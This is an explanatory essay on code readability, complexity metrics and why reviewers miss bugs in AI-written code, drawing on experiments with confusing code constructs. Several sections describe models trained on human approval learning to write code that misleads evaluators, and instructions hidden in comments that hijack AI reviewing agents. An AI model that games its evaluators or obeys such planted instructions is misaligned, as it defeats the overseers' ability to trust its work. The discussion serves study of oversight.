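# Code readability, complexity and the detection of bugs in AI-generated code

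## What reviewers check, and what makes code hard to read

Code readability is how easily a person can take in the text of a program, including its layout, names, comments and idiom. Programmers care about it mainly because they read far more code than they write. It can also affect whether software works, because the person who approves a program has to notice when its logic is wrong. A bug, or defect, is a place where the program does something other than what its specification requires. When a language model writes the program, the person approving it may be the first human to read it. That person can miss a mistake because the code is tangled, or because it looks tidy enough that they stop checking, so it isn't obvious how much the look of the code matters or in which direction.

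### Reviews, specifications and tests

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it joins the shared codebase. The code review chapter of Google's book on software engineering describes a typical cycle. The author uploads the change with a short description, a colleague reads the differences from the old code and comments on them, the author revises, and the colleague marks the change "looks good to me". At Google, the colleague uses that mark to confirm that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. A further approval, called "readability", comes from an engineer trained in the language's conventions, who checks for style and needless complexity. One person often gives all the approvals. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* has similar checklist items, such as whether functions are too complex and whether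 the code is easy to understand.

Google considers finding bugs a less important part of code review than keeping code understandable as the codebase grows. *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, a study of teams at Microsoft, found that finding defects was the main motivation for reviewing, but that reviews were less about defects than expected and brought other benefits, such as spreading knowledge around the team. The study also identified understanding the change as the key aspect of reviewing. That makes sense, because a reviewer who can't tell what a change does can't compare it with what it should do.

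Leslie Lamport's *Specifying Systems* defines a specification as a written description of what a system is supposed to do. In everyday work, it may be only a sentence in a request, with the rest left to common sense.

A unit test runs a small piece of a program to check it against one part of its specification. Google uses the term for tests of narrow scope, such as those covering a single function or class, and recommends writing one for each behaviour in the form "given, when, then". For example, given an empty bank account, when someone tries to withdraw money, then the bank rejects the transaction. A failing test points to a bug in the code or in the test, but a passing test is harder to interpret. NIST, the US standards agency, observed in its 1996 guide to structured testing that testing may find no errors because the software is good or because the testing is bad.

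An evaluator can judge whether a program is correct by following its logic and comparing it with the specification, or by running it on examples and checking the outputs. People mix the two methods, but running examples is tempting when the logic is hard to follow. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found in a pilot study that evaluators often relied on their own unit tests, which used simple inputs and averaged about 2.4 per program.

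### One bug, written twice

The leap-year rule makes a convenient small specification. As the U.S. Naval Observatory gives it, a year that 4 divides exactly is a leap year, unless 100 also divides it, in which case it is a leap year only if 400 does too. So 1900 was not a leap year and 2000 was. Here are two Python functions that both leave out the 400-year part. (The `%` sign gives the remainder after division, so `year % 4 == 0` means that 4 divides the year exactly.)

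```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    """Return True for leap years in the Gregorian calendar."""
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

```python
def chk(y):
    f = 0
    g = 0
    if y % 4 == 0:
        f = 1
        if y % 100 == 0:
            g = 1
    if f == 1:
        if g == 1:
            f = 0
    return f == 1
```

Both functions give the same answer for every year, and both wrongly return `False` for 2000. The bug in `is_leap_year` is in the last line, where `year % 100 != 0` should be followed by `or year % 400 == 0`. The bug in `chk` is in the line `if y % 100 == 0:`, which should set the flag `g` only when the year is not divisible by 400.

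This is a bug of omission. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) stresses the difference between omission and commission. In a bug of commission, the wrong code is on the screen, but to notice an omission, the reader must already have an idea of what the code is meant to do.

Either version could be the one more likely to get past a reviewer. In `chk`, the reader has to keep track of two unnamed flags through four `if` statements, and may have little attention left for the calendar rule. In `is_leap_year`, the whole rule is on one line, so anyone who remembers the 400-year exception should notice at once that it is missing. But the name and the comment both present the function as correct, and the line looks a lot like the rule as most people half remember it.

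Running examples doesn't help much here unless the evaluator already suspects the bug. Testing 2023, 2024 and 1900 executes every line of both functions and takes every decision both ways, yet every answer is correct. NIST warns that tests derived from the code may not reveal a requirement that the program never implements. The years that expose the bug, such as 1600, 2000 and 2400 on the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* page, occur once every 400 years, so a tester who picked years at random would need to try many of them.

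### Readability, complexity, verbosity and idiom

The two functions would make a poor experiment because they differ in too many ways at once. If reviewers did worse on `chk`, nobody could tell which difference caused it.

Part of the problem is readability in the ordinary sense, which renaming `chk`, `f` and `g` would improve without changing the logic. Another part is complexity, meaning how many decisions the code contains and how they are nested, which better names wouldn't reduce. The code is also verbose, meaning it uses more text than the job needs. `chk` takes eleven lines to do the work of one expression. Verbose code can still be simple, as a long list of plain assignments is. Finally, `chk` is unidiomatic, meaning that fluent users of the language wouldn't write it that way. It stores 1 and 0 and then compares them with 1, which looks odd to a Python programmer because Python has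 `True` and `False` for this purpose. It may look fine to someone who learned on another language, so idiom, unlike line count, depends on the reader.

*Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) points out that software engineers use "readability", "legibility", "understandability" and "comprehensibility" with overlapping meanings. It proposes keeping "legibility" for visual matters such as spacing and indentation, and "readability" for structure and wording. Most authors use "readability" for both. Research on AI oversight uses "legibility" in another sense, for how easily a reader with limited time or skill can check whether an output is correct. "Understandability" is best kept for how well a reader can say what a program does, as measured by questions or tasks rather than by opinion.

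Complexity has a standard number. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, proposed drawing each routine as a graph, with a node for every stretch of code that runs straight through and an edge for every way that control can pass from one stretch to another. For one connected routine with *e* edges and *n* nodes, the cyclomatic complexity is

*v* = *e* − *n* + 2

This is the number of independent paths through the routine, meaning the size of a smallest set of paths that can be added and subtracted to produce all the others. McCabe didn't count every path because loops can make the total infinite. If every decision has two outcomes, *v* can be found without a drawing, as the number of decisions plus one. A compound condition counts once for each of its parts, since `if A and B` works like one `if` inside another. Python's `and` skips its second part when the first is false, so it creates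 a branch even outside an `if` statement, and under NIST's counting rules such an operator adds one.

In `is_leap_year`, the nodes are the two divisibility checks and the return. The first check has edges to the second check and to the return, and the second has one edge, to the return. In `chk`, the nodes are four blocks of code that end in an `if`, two assignments that run only under a condition, and the return. Each block that ends in an `if` has two outgoing edges, and each assignment has one.

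| | `is_leap_year` | `chk` |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 3 | 10 |
| Nodes | 3 | 7 |
| Edges − nodes + 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Decisions + 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Answer for 1900 | `False` (right) | `False` (right) |
| Answer for 2000 | `False` (wrong) | `False` (wrong) |

Adding the missing rule to `is_leap_year` would introduce an `or` and raise its complexity from 2 to 3. The correct function is more complex because the calendar itself contains that extra decision. Complexity that any correct program must have is called essential complexity. The flags in `chk` add accidental complexity, which a rewrite could remove without changing what the function does.

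Cyclomatic complexity has little to do with length. NIST shows one routine of 282 lines with a complexity of 1, and another of 30 lines with a complexity of 28. The score also doesn't depend on names, comments or layout, so `chk` would still score 5 with excellent names. The number of possible paths can grow much faster than the score. McCabe's example, a 50-line program made of 25 `if` statements in a row, has up to 33.5 million distinct paths but a cyclomatic complexity of 26. McCabe suggested 10 as a reasonable upper limit for a single routine, and NIST reports that routines with higher scores tend to contain more errors. Whether the score also predicts how hard people find code to understand is a separate question.

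### What experiments measure

Experiments on reading code mostly measure one of four things: how readable people think the code is, how long they take to read it, whether they can predict its output, and whether they find its defects. Reviewers of AI-written code need to do the last of these, but few experiments measure it. Oliveira and colleagues reviewed 54 studies that compared different ways of writing equivalent code. Thirty of the studies measured opinion, and nine of those measured nothing else. Time was measured in 27. Forty-five measured some form of correctness, which ranged from predicting output to recalling parts of the code from memory. Only ten asked people to find and fix bugs.

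Readers' opinions are the weakest stand-in for how well they understand code. Feitelson describes work by Scalabrino and colleagues that distinguishes perceived understanding, where readers say they have understood a piece of code, from actual understanding, where they answer questions about it correctly. Feitelson calls it debatable whether the questions they used show full understanding. For a reviewer, the dangerous case is perceived understanding without actual understanding. Someone who finds `is_leap_year` pleasant to read and feels sure of having understood it has, if anything, less reason to check it against the leap-year rules.

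Reading time is ambiguous, because a slow reader may be struggling or just careful, and a fast one may have understood the code or accepted it without checking closely. Code that takes longer to read can also differ from code that causes more mistakes. Feitelson describes an experiment in which people took a bit longer to read loops that counted downwards, but made more mistakes on loops with an unusual start or end. The suggested explanation is that time reflects difficulty and errors reflect surprise. If so, code can mislead people without slowing them down, and a study that measured only time would miss the effect.

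Correct prediction of output is much better evidence, since it at least shows that the reader knows what the code does. People who can't work out what a construct does will presumably have trouble spotting its misuse. But a reader can predict output by stepping through the instructions one at a time, much as the computer would, without knowing what the program is for. A reader could correctly work out that `chk(2000)` returns `False` and never notice that the answer is wrong. To find the bug, the reader has to think of trying 2000 and then compare the result with the specification.

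Even a count of defects found needs careful interpretation, because defects differ in how much understanding it takes to find them. Feitelson notes that people can find some technical errors, such as the use of an object that doesn't exist, by scanning the code superficially. Only errors of meaning require real understanding. An experiment made up mostly of technical errors could find that style hardly matters, but that result wouldn't show whether style affects how well people find errors of meaning.

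### From missed bugs to wrong approvals

For a reviewer who gives a plain yes or no, the natural measure of missed bugs is the false positive rate: the share of wrong programs that evaluators accept as correct. ("Positive" here means a verdict of "correct". People who write about bug-finding tools often use "false positive" for the opposite mistake, a false alarm about good code.)

The false positive rate describes what happens to wrong programs. A company that ships whatever its reviewers approve will care more about a different number, the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Getting from one to the other takes two more quantities. Let *w* be the share of all submitted programs that are wrong, *f* the false positive rate, and *a* the share of correct programs that reviewers accept. Wrong programs that get through make up *wf* of everything submitted, and correct ones that get through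 make up (1 − *w*)*a*. So the share of accepted code that is wrong is

*wf* / (*wf* + (1 − *w*)*a*)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of 1,000 programs are wrong and reviewers accept 90% of the correct ones, or 450. With a false positive rate of 0.3, they also accept 150 wrong programs, so 25% of the 600 accepted programs are wrong. If harder-to-read code raised the false positive rate to 0.5, they would accept 250 wrong programs, and about 36% of the 700 accepted programs would be wrong.

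The share is much lower when the programmer, human or AI, is better. If only one program in ten is wrong and everything else stays the same, the same rise in the false positive rate increases the share from about 3.6% to about 5.8%. The reviewers get worse by the same amount, but there are far fewer bad programs for them to miss.

A false positive rate means little without the acceptance rate for correct code. If reviewers accept wrong and correct programs equally often, so that *f* equals *a*, the formula reduces to *w*, and the accepted programs are wrong as often as the submitted ones. A change in coding style that made reviewers more lenient or more suspicious of all code would raise or lower both rates, without necessarily changing how well they tell correct programs from wrong ones.

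### Training on approval

Human verdicts on code can also influence the models that write it, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually collect human judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to imitate those judgements, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well with the second. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: what the developers really want, such as a correct program; the rating that a person short of time would give; and the score actually used in training, because asking a person every time would cost too much. This last score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the correctness that the developers want, but it misses the errors that the human raters miss. If raters would try 2023, 2024 and 1900 and then approve, a proxy that imitates them well gives a leap-year function without the 400-year rule the same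 score as a correct one. Training then does not favour the correct function, and whether it goes further and favours wrong code that is harder to read is disputed.

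## Four views on why reviewers miss bugs in AI-written code

People disagree about why reviewers miss bugs in AI-written code. Some blame convoluted code, and others blame code that looks so clean that nobody checks it properly. A third group thinks that reading the code wouldn't catch these bugs in either case. A fourth expects the problems to become too hard for the reviewers. These explanations overlap a fair amount but lead to quite different advice.

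### Convoluted code hides errors, and training selects for it

Wen and colleagues start from the gap between what is correct and what looks correct to a person. Evaluators have little time and attention, so they take shortcuts and tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A proxy reward based on their approval has the same weaknesses. Wen and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Human approval might track correctness fairly well at first, but much less well after a model has been trained to get it.

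We should expect convoluted code in particular because training selects against only the mistakes that evaluators notice. When an evaluator notices that a program is wrong, the model gets a low reward and becomes less likely to write similar programs. If the evaluator misses the mistake, the model gets the same reward as it would for a correct program.

Suppose half of a model's wrong programs are plain and half are convoluted, and that evaluators approve 20% of the plain ones and 60% of the convoluted ones. Out of 100 wrong programs, 10 plain and 30 convoluted ones earn a reward, so 75% of the rewarded mistakes are convoluted. If the model's next mistakes have the same mix as the rewarded ones, another round raises the share to 90%. Real training is messier, but this shift could happen without the developers or the model intending any deception.

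The view that training selects for convoluted bugs depends on three conditions. Evaluators must approve convoluted mistakes more often than plain ones; if they rejected whatever they couldn't follow, training would favour plain code instead. The model must also be making mistakes, since a correct program earns the reward without misleading anyone. Finally, the score must depend on somebody reading the code, either directly or through a model trained to imitate human evaluators. If developers score programs only by running them, tangled and clear programs with the same outputs earn the same reward, so a drift towards tangled code would need another explanation.

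If the argument is right, the problem is worse than an ordinary flaw in a training score. When a model exploits a flaw only in the automatic score, people can still look at the output and reject it. Wen and colleagues worry about models that also fool the people checking the output. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) raises the same general worry, that training which strongly exploits systematic flaws in human evaluation could produce dangerous models.

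### Code that looks right is the greater danger

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) calls this requirement a control gate and argues that AI assistance removes it. If an AI-written change has passed the automated tests, the reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and nothing will reveal the mistake at that point.

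The reviewer therefore has to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis argues that people are bad at this. They judge partly by how easy the code feels to read. They also think they understand how things work in far more detail than they do, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. The original study asked students about devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and Spinellis suspects that the same illusion applies to algorithms and software architecture. Junior programmers may be most at risk, because they would need the skills they lack to notice that they lack them.

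Human programmers make mistakes for many reasons, such as slips, overload or a misread specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot them. Spinellis argues that faulty code from language models looks plausible because the models generate likely continuations of text. That explanation is probably incomplete, since developers train models further after they have learned to predict text. But if this later training rewards approval, and the raters like tidy code, it should make the code look even more polished.

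Spinellis says automation bias makes this worse. People who get recommendations from an automated system tend to check less for themselves. They accept bad suggestions, such as a duplicated routine, and overlook omissions, such as a missing test. The missing 400-year rule in `is_leap_year` is this kind of omission.

Many practitioners describe something similar. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a causal theory from a sample of articles and Reddit threads about code review. They propose that the clean, idiomatic look of AI-written code, which they call "surface plausibility", makes reviewers read less deeply and so find fewer bugs. They also propose that reviewers who distrust AI-written code read it more carefully, which can make up for the effect of its polish. The theory is based on what practitioners report and argue, and Agarwal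 and colleagues present it as something for others to test.

So the problem might fade as reviewers learn. Spinellis advises even more vigilance, which doesn't quite fit the rest of the argument. If people can't tell when they have failed to understand a change, they also can't tell which changes need the extra vigilance.

### Reading was never a strong check

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, accepts much of this diagnosis but goes further, concluding that most changes don't need a human reviewer at all. Monperrus cites earlier work at Microsoft to argue that reviewers are good at finding surface issues but unreliable at finding deep logic errors. A language model can produce hundreds of lines of consistent, plausible code whose errors appear only when someone runs the full test suite or traces how data moves through the program. Someone who just reads the changed lines can't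 easily find them. In practice, Monperrus argues, the reviewer approves because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long.

The second part of the case is that reviewers have limited time. According to figures Monperrus cites, developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. AI tools increase the amount of code but not the hours available to read it. Either the review queue grows or reviewers skim, and a company that requires human approval for everything may lose both speed and quality.

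Monperrus would have AI agents review every change, separately from the agent that wrote it. An agent can read the whole file, the tests and the project's history along with the changed lines, and it can both suggest a fix and try it out. People would still review high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person must answer, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The last category could be very large, because many everyday specifications are partly unwritten.

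Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing model may approve a bad change without expressing any doubt, or share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. Someone can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment, an attack with no complete defence so far. To reduce missed bugs, Monperrus suggests that several different models should all have to approve a change before it goes through. How much this helps depends on whether the models miss different bugs. Three reviewers that each miss 20% of bugs would together miss only 0.8% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they all missed the same bugs.

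Others who want to stop reading code put less trust in AI reviewers. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain argues that a second agent brought in for "fresh eyes" has the same blind spots as the first, though he still includes one among several imperfect checks. He would rather have people review specifications and acceptance criteria before any code exists, and then run tests derived from those criteria. He warns that letting an agent write both the code and the tests only moves the problem, because somebody still has to trust it to test the right things. Jain runs a company that sells tools to software teams, so he has a stake in this.

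Kleppmann (2025, *Prediction*) and de Moura (2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*) hope to rely on machine-checked proofs, which cover every possible input. De Moura cites Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL security library that two years of code review missed. Kleppmann expects people to stop reading AI-written code, much as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces, but concedes that someone would still have to check that the proof establishes the right properties.

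### The problems will outgrow the reviewers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), another OpenAI paper, describes a hypothetical superhuman model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People would not be able to reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Honest answers matter because a confused reviewer would normally ask the code's author. McAleese and colleagues expect that even seasoned experts will soon be unable to assess the quality of what models produce.

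No reader could understand a million lines of code, whatever it did, so the example mixes size with difficulty. Difficulty alone can be enough to stop a reader from judging whether code is correct. A short program can test whether a number is prime by doing arithmetic with a fixed list of constants. A reader may follow every line and still not know whether the list is long enough, because that depends on number theory, which the code doesn't explain. Better names wouldn't help, because this complexity is essential rather than accidental, in Fred Brooks's terms.

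Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so reviewers can often judge solutions they couldn't have written. RLHF depends on this, as McAleese and colleagues point out. The difference is easiest to see for single answers. Anyone can check two factors of a number by multiplying them, but no collection of correct answers proves that a program can find the factors of every number.

Burns and colleagues think this problem may be solvable. They reason that a model able to write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. Human supervisors would then only have to draw out that information, and their imperfect judgements might be enough. McAleese and colleagues would train models to point out problems so that people can judge better. If either approach works, people could keep control of what gets approved even if their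 own reading becomes too weak to be the main check.

### Where the views fit together

Convoluted code and plausible code can both cause missed bugs, in different ways. A reader who gets lost in nested conditions may give up on the logic and run a few easy examples, while one who trusts a function's name may never start tracing the logic. One program could cause both problems if it had the body of `chk` with the name and comment from `is_leap_year`. The reader would have a reason not to check the logic, and would find it hard to follow if they did.

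Agarwal and colleagues also distinguish two causes of missed bugs. In their theory, reviewers pay less attention to code that looks plausible. They also review less effectively, even when they try hard, if the code is "opaque", meaning that no one can say why it is the way it is. Opaque code isn't necessarily convoluted, since even clear code can lack a known reason, but convoluted code would presumably also cause some careful reviewers to miss bugs.

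The selection argument also fits both views equally well, because training on approval should favour any feature that gets mistakes past evaluators, whether that is tangled code or a reassuring comment. Wen and colleagues' model wrote less readable programs after training on a stand-in for approval, but it also made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first.

The views disagree mostly about what to do. If convoluted code causes most of the misses, developers should get models to write simpler code. If polished code causes most of them, tidying could make things worse, unless it also makes the logic easier to see. Monperrus would put the effort into automated checks instead. If the difficulty of the problems limits what reviewers can catch, simpler code is still worth having but will only help for a while.

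### The questions that divide them

Evidence could settle much of this, at least in part.

- Do people miss more bugs in tangled code, or do they just read it more slowly? Wen and colleagues' argument gains if the same bug gets past more reviewers in a convoluted version while they accept correct code about as often as before. It loses its first step if reviewers slow down and catch just as much. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, summarise, favours the argument: greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions.
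- How much of the trouble comes from size? If splitting a large change into well-ordered pieces lets reviewers find the bugs again, Burns and colleagues' million lines are less worrying than they sound. If reviewers fail on the small pieces too, difficulty is the better explanation.
- Do good names and comments put reviewers off their guard? Spinellis would be right to worry if people found fewer bugs under reassuring names than under neutral ones. But a good name also tells the reader what the code should do, and that could make a mismatch easier to spot.
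- Does training on approval make wrong code harder to read? Wen and colleagues report that it did in their experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that bugs in the setup may explain much of the result. A realistic experiment that rewarded the approval of people who had read the code would test the argument more directly. It could also find that training produces polished mistakes, in which case selection would be real but would support Spinellis's diagnosis.
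- What do current models actually write? If their code is mostly plain and conventional, convolution can't explain many missed bugs, however badly it affects readers.
- Do reviewers relax when they know that an AI wrote the code? Automation bias predicts that they will check less. If they check more and catch more, scepticism is doing its job.
- Do AI reviewers miss the same bugs as the models that write the code? Monperrus's proposal needs their mistakes to be reasonably independent. It would also suffer if confusing code threw off AI reviewers as much as people.
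- Are specifications easier to judge than code? Jain and Kleppmann both need people to get this part right. The title of Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, is a bad sign for them, since assertions are small statements of what should be true when a program runs.
- Can a rewrite make a stronger model's correct code reviewable? If people can judge the code reliably once someone has simplified it, the obstacle was accidental complexity. If they still can't, even with plenty of time and a good explanation, Burns and colleagues are right about where the limit lies.

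## Do confusing constructs and tangled control flow make people miss bugs?

Convoluted code makes people miss a bug only if they misunderstand what the code does and that misunderstanding stops them from noticing the bug. Most experiments test only whether people misunderstand the code, usually by giving programmers two versions of it and asking what each one prints.

### Atoms of confusion

A few small pieces of code may cause most of the difficulty in a confusing program. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, tried to isolate the smallest of these, which they call atoms of confusion. They count a reader as confused when the output the reader expects differs from what the computer produces, so the measure doesn't depend on taste in style. An atom must also have a clearer equivalent that does the same thing, because otherwise it would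 be hard to tell whether the difficulty came from the code or from the task itself.

One atom is the omitted curly brace. Here it is in a made-up line of C:

```c
if (paid) send_receipt(); ship_order();
```

It's easy to read this as "if the customer has paid, send a receipt and ship the order". But without braces, an `if` in C controls only the next statement, so the order ships whether or not the customer has paid. The clear equivalent is:

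```c
if (paid) {
    send_receipt();
}
ship_order();
```

If the shop requires payment before shipping, both versions have the same bug. A reviewer who misreads the one-line version thinks it is correct. In the longer version, `ship_order()` is visibly outside the condition. Gopstein and colleagues didn't test whether misreading code makes reviewers miss bugs, though. They gave people tiny programs with no stated purpose and asked what the programs would print.

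The team took its candidate patterns from winners of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, where programmers compete to write the most confusing program. Two researchers picked 19 patterns that they both found confusing, and the team wrote three short examples of each, with and without the pattern. The 73 participants each worked through 84 snippets by hand. The snippets averaged about four lines and used uninformative variable names like `V1`.

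For 15 of the 19 patterns, people made significantly more mistakes when the pattern was there. The largest effect came from writing 11 as `013`. In C, a number that starts with 0 is in base 8, so `013` means one eight plus three, but it's natural to read it as 13. The share of correct answers was 60 percentage points higher when the snippet had `11` instead. The smallest significant effect, 10 points, came from writing `if (4 % 2)` instead of `if ((4 % 2) != 0)`.

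Two of the four patterns that did not cause significantly more mistakes only add unnecessary code. One sets a variable and then immediately overwrites it, and the other stores a constant in a variable for no reason. A little verbosity therefore seems harmless in a four-line program, but we can't tell from this whether a few hundred lines of verbose code would be harmless too.

Idiomatic code isn't necessarily safe either. Omitting braces lowered participants' scores by about 14 points in Gopstein and colleagues' study, yet they list the Linux and NASA style guides among those that recommend it. The conditional operator (`a ? b : c`, a compressed `if`) had a larger effect, and Kernighan and Pike recommend it in their well-known book on programming practice.

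In a second experiment, 43 people predicted the output of four larger, contest-winning programs. The researchers first cleaned up each program's layout and names, then made one version that kept the atoms and another that replaced them. Nobody saw both versions of the same program. People got significantly more of the output right with the clarified version of all four programs. They were also five times as likely to get everything right and gave up a quarter as often. This shows that atoms can add up to a serious obstacle, but contest winners contain far more of them than normal software does.

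### Errors and opinions in the Java replication

Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the snippet experiment with 132 computer science students. Most of those who gave their year of study were first-years. Each student predicted the output of seven randomly chosen snippets. Of the 14 patterns that could carry over to Java, seven led to significantly more mistakes.

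Langhout and Aniche report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of a mistake are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and the ratio is the odds with the atom divided by the odds without it. Their abstract gives a range of 2.7 to 56 for the seven patterns, but their conclusion gives 4.6 to 56. The results table supports 2.7, which is the ratio for the pre-increment operator (`a = ++b`, which adds one to `b` before copying it to `a`). The second-lowest ratio, 4.6, is for omitted braces.

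Langhout and Aniche describe their odds ratios as how many times "more likely" students were to make a mistake, but odds ratios exaggerate that when mistakes are common. For pre-increment, the error rate rose from 27% to 50%, which is less than double. The confidence interval for this pattern also starts at 1.00, the value for no effect, and the analysis didn't correct for testing 14 patterns at once, so the result could easily be chance.

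The odds ratio of 56 comes from code with neither braces nor indentation. Seventeen of 33 answers were wrong with the atom, and none of 26 were wrong without it. Langhout and Aniche added 0.5 to each count because the odds ratio would otherwise be infinite. The effect is probably real, but the confidence interval runs from about 3 to 999, which is too wide to show how big the effect is.

The totals are more informative. Students got 37% of answers wrong when an atom was present and 13% when it wasn't. (The paper's text gives smaller totals than its table, but the error rates are almost the same.)

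Langhout and Aniche also showed students both versions side by side and asked which was more confusing. Their opinions turned out to be a poor guide to their mistakes:

| Pattern | Effect size in C | Wrong answers in Java, with and without the pattern | Students who found the pattern more confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-8 number, `013` | 0.60* | 80% and 45%* | 28% |
| Logic used to control what runs, `V1 && F2()` | 0.41* | 81% and 29%* | 56% |
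| Post-increment, `V1 = V2++` | 0.34* | 55% and 9%* | 66% |
| Type conversion, `(int) 1.99f` | 0.29* | 57% and 5%* | 29% |
| Conditional operator | 0.23* | 21% and 0% | 61% |
| Omitted braces | 0.14* | 41% and 13%* | 93% |
| Arithmetic used as logic, `(V1-3) * (V2-4)` | 0.03 | 14% and 0% | 71% |

(The C figures come from Gopstein and colleagues and the Java ones from Langhout and Aniche. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.)

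Almost everyone disliked the missing braces, and most disliked the odd arithmetic, though it caused few mistakes. Students got most of the `013` snippets wrong, sometimes after answering quite quickly, yet more of them picked the clear version as the confusing one than picked the `013` version.

For a reviewer, `013` is probably worse than a line that is obviously confusing. A reviewer who notices their confusion can slow down, look up the rule or ask the author, but one who reads `013` as 13 has no reason to, because the line looks simple. So some of the atoms evidence supports the worry about plausible code as much as the worry about convoluted code.

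### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, had 14 programmers reason out loud about eight C snippets each, which can reveal thinking that a count of wrong answers doesn't. Five were master's students and nine were professional C++ programmers.

The 2017 experiment used a snippet with the condition `0 && 1 || 2` to test whether people know that C groups `&&` ("and") before `||` ("or"). The condition means "(0 and 1) or 2", which is true because C treats every number except 0 as true. Two students got it wrong, but for reasons unrelated to the grouping. One didn't know that 2 counts as true, and the other seemed to think that a condition had to mention a variable.

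One professional got the right answer despite wrongly believing that C gives `&&` and `||` equal priority and works from left to right. With `2 || 1 && 0`, that belief gives false, when the correct answer is true. A reviewer with the same belief could pass the test and still approve a faulty condition in real code.

The study's 17 wrong answers were all on snippets designed to be confusing. Ten seemed to come only from the atom being tested. The other seven came partly or wholly from something else, such as another construct or a lapse of attention. So experiments that score output can miss some misunderstandings and attribute others to the wrong construct. Comparing versions still shows that one causes more mistakes, but the explanation for the difference may be wrong.

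The students made 14 of the 17 errors. They got 35% of their answers wrong, against about 4% for the professionals. There were only nine professionals, and five of them wrote a popular C++ library, so they were hardly typical. Still, the gap is a good reason to doubt that the large effects in student experiments carry over to experienced reviewers. The most common cause of error was that a student had never seen the construct, which a few years of C would presumably fix. That experience wouldn't help a professional approving code in a language they barely know.

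### Atoms in real projects and reviews

*Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) searched 14 popular C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, for the 15 confirmed atoms and found one about every 23 lines. It also found a strong correlation between atoms and commits that fix bugs. But the difficult parts of a program may have more dense code and more bugs even if neither causes the other. Atoms could also lead programmers to write bugs without making reviewers worse at finding them.

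*Evaluating Atoms of Confusion in the Context of Code Reviews* (Bogachenkova, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) examined a sample of 368 pull requests (proposed changes that others can comment on before they are added to the codebase) from a large open-source Java project. A tool found the atoms, and two of the researchers read the reviewers' comments on specific lines for signs of confusion. Reviewers expressed confusion in 49% of the pull requests with atoms and 52% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

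Bogachenkova and colleagues expected to find a relationship. They suggest that experienced developers may not find atoms confusing, which would fit the think-aloud study, or that confused reviewers may say nothing or ask the author elsewhere. Another explanation is that the study and the laboratory experiments measure different things. A reviewer who confidently misreads a line won't leave a comment expressing confusion.

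The comparison was also quite coarse. It was based on whether a pull request had any atoms and any confused comments, even if they were on different lines. Reviewers also get confused for other reasons. Langhout and Aniche cite work by Ebert and colleagues which found that reviewers often don't understand the context of a change well, and clearer syntax wouldn't help with that. I take the null result as some evidence that atoms aren't a major source of conscious confusion in reviews, but nobody counted the bugs, so it can't show whether atoms cause reviewers to miss them.

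### Nesting, loops and conditions

Most atoms test whether someone knows a rule of the language, whereas tangled control flow makes the reader keep several conditions in mind at once. The `chk` function from earlier does this even though it uses only constructs a Python beginner would recognise.

Cyclomatic complexity, McCabe's count of independent paths, doesn't seem to be a good measure of this difficulty. *Influencia del uso de recomendaciones de legibilidad en la facilidad de comprensión* (Lubo Argumedo, 2019), a master's thesis from Colombia, cites several studies in which the score had no relation to how readable developers found the code. The thesis also describes work by Scalabrino and colleagues, who examined more than a hundred features of code and found none that correlated with their measures of understanding. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data using combinations of features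 and found only a small correlation.

One problem with McCabe's count is that it gives every decision the same weight. Langhout and Aniche summarise an experiment in which Ajami and colleagues asked 220 professional programmers to interpret short snippets that did similar things in different ways. Snippets with `for` loops were much harder to understand than snippets with `if` statements, although a loop and an `if` each add one to the score. Negated conditions also made code harder to understand. Structure therefore affects experienced readers, at least in how hard they find the code.

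Making the structure of code more visible can speed people up. In *Seeing confusion through a new lens*, an eye-tracking experiment with novices, clarifying the order of operations in an expression cut the time spent looking at that part of the code by 38.6% and the number of attempts at an answer by 28%. In the Java replication, the same pattern led to more mistakes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

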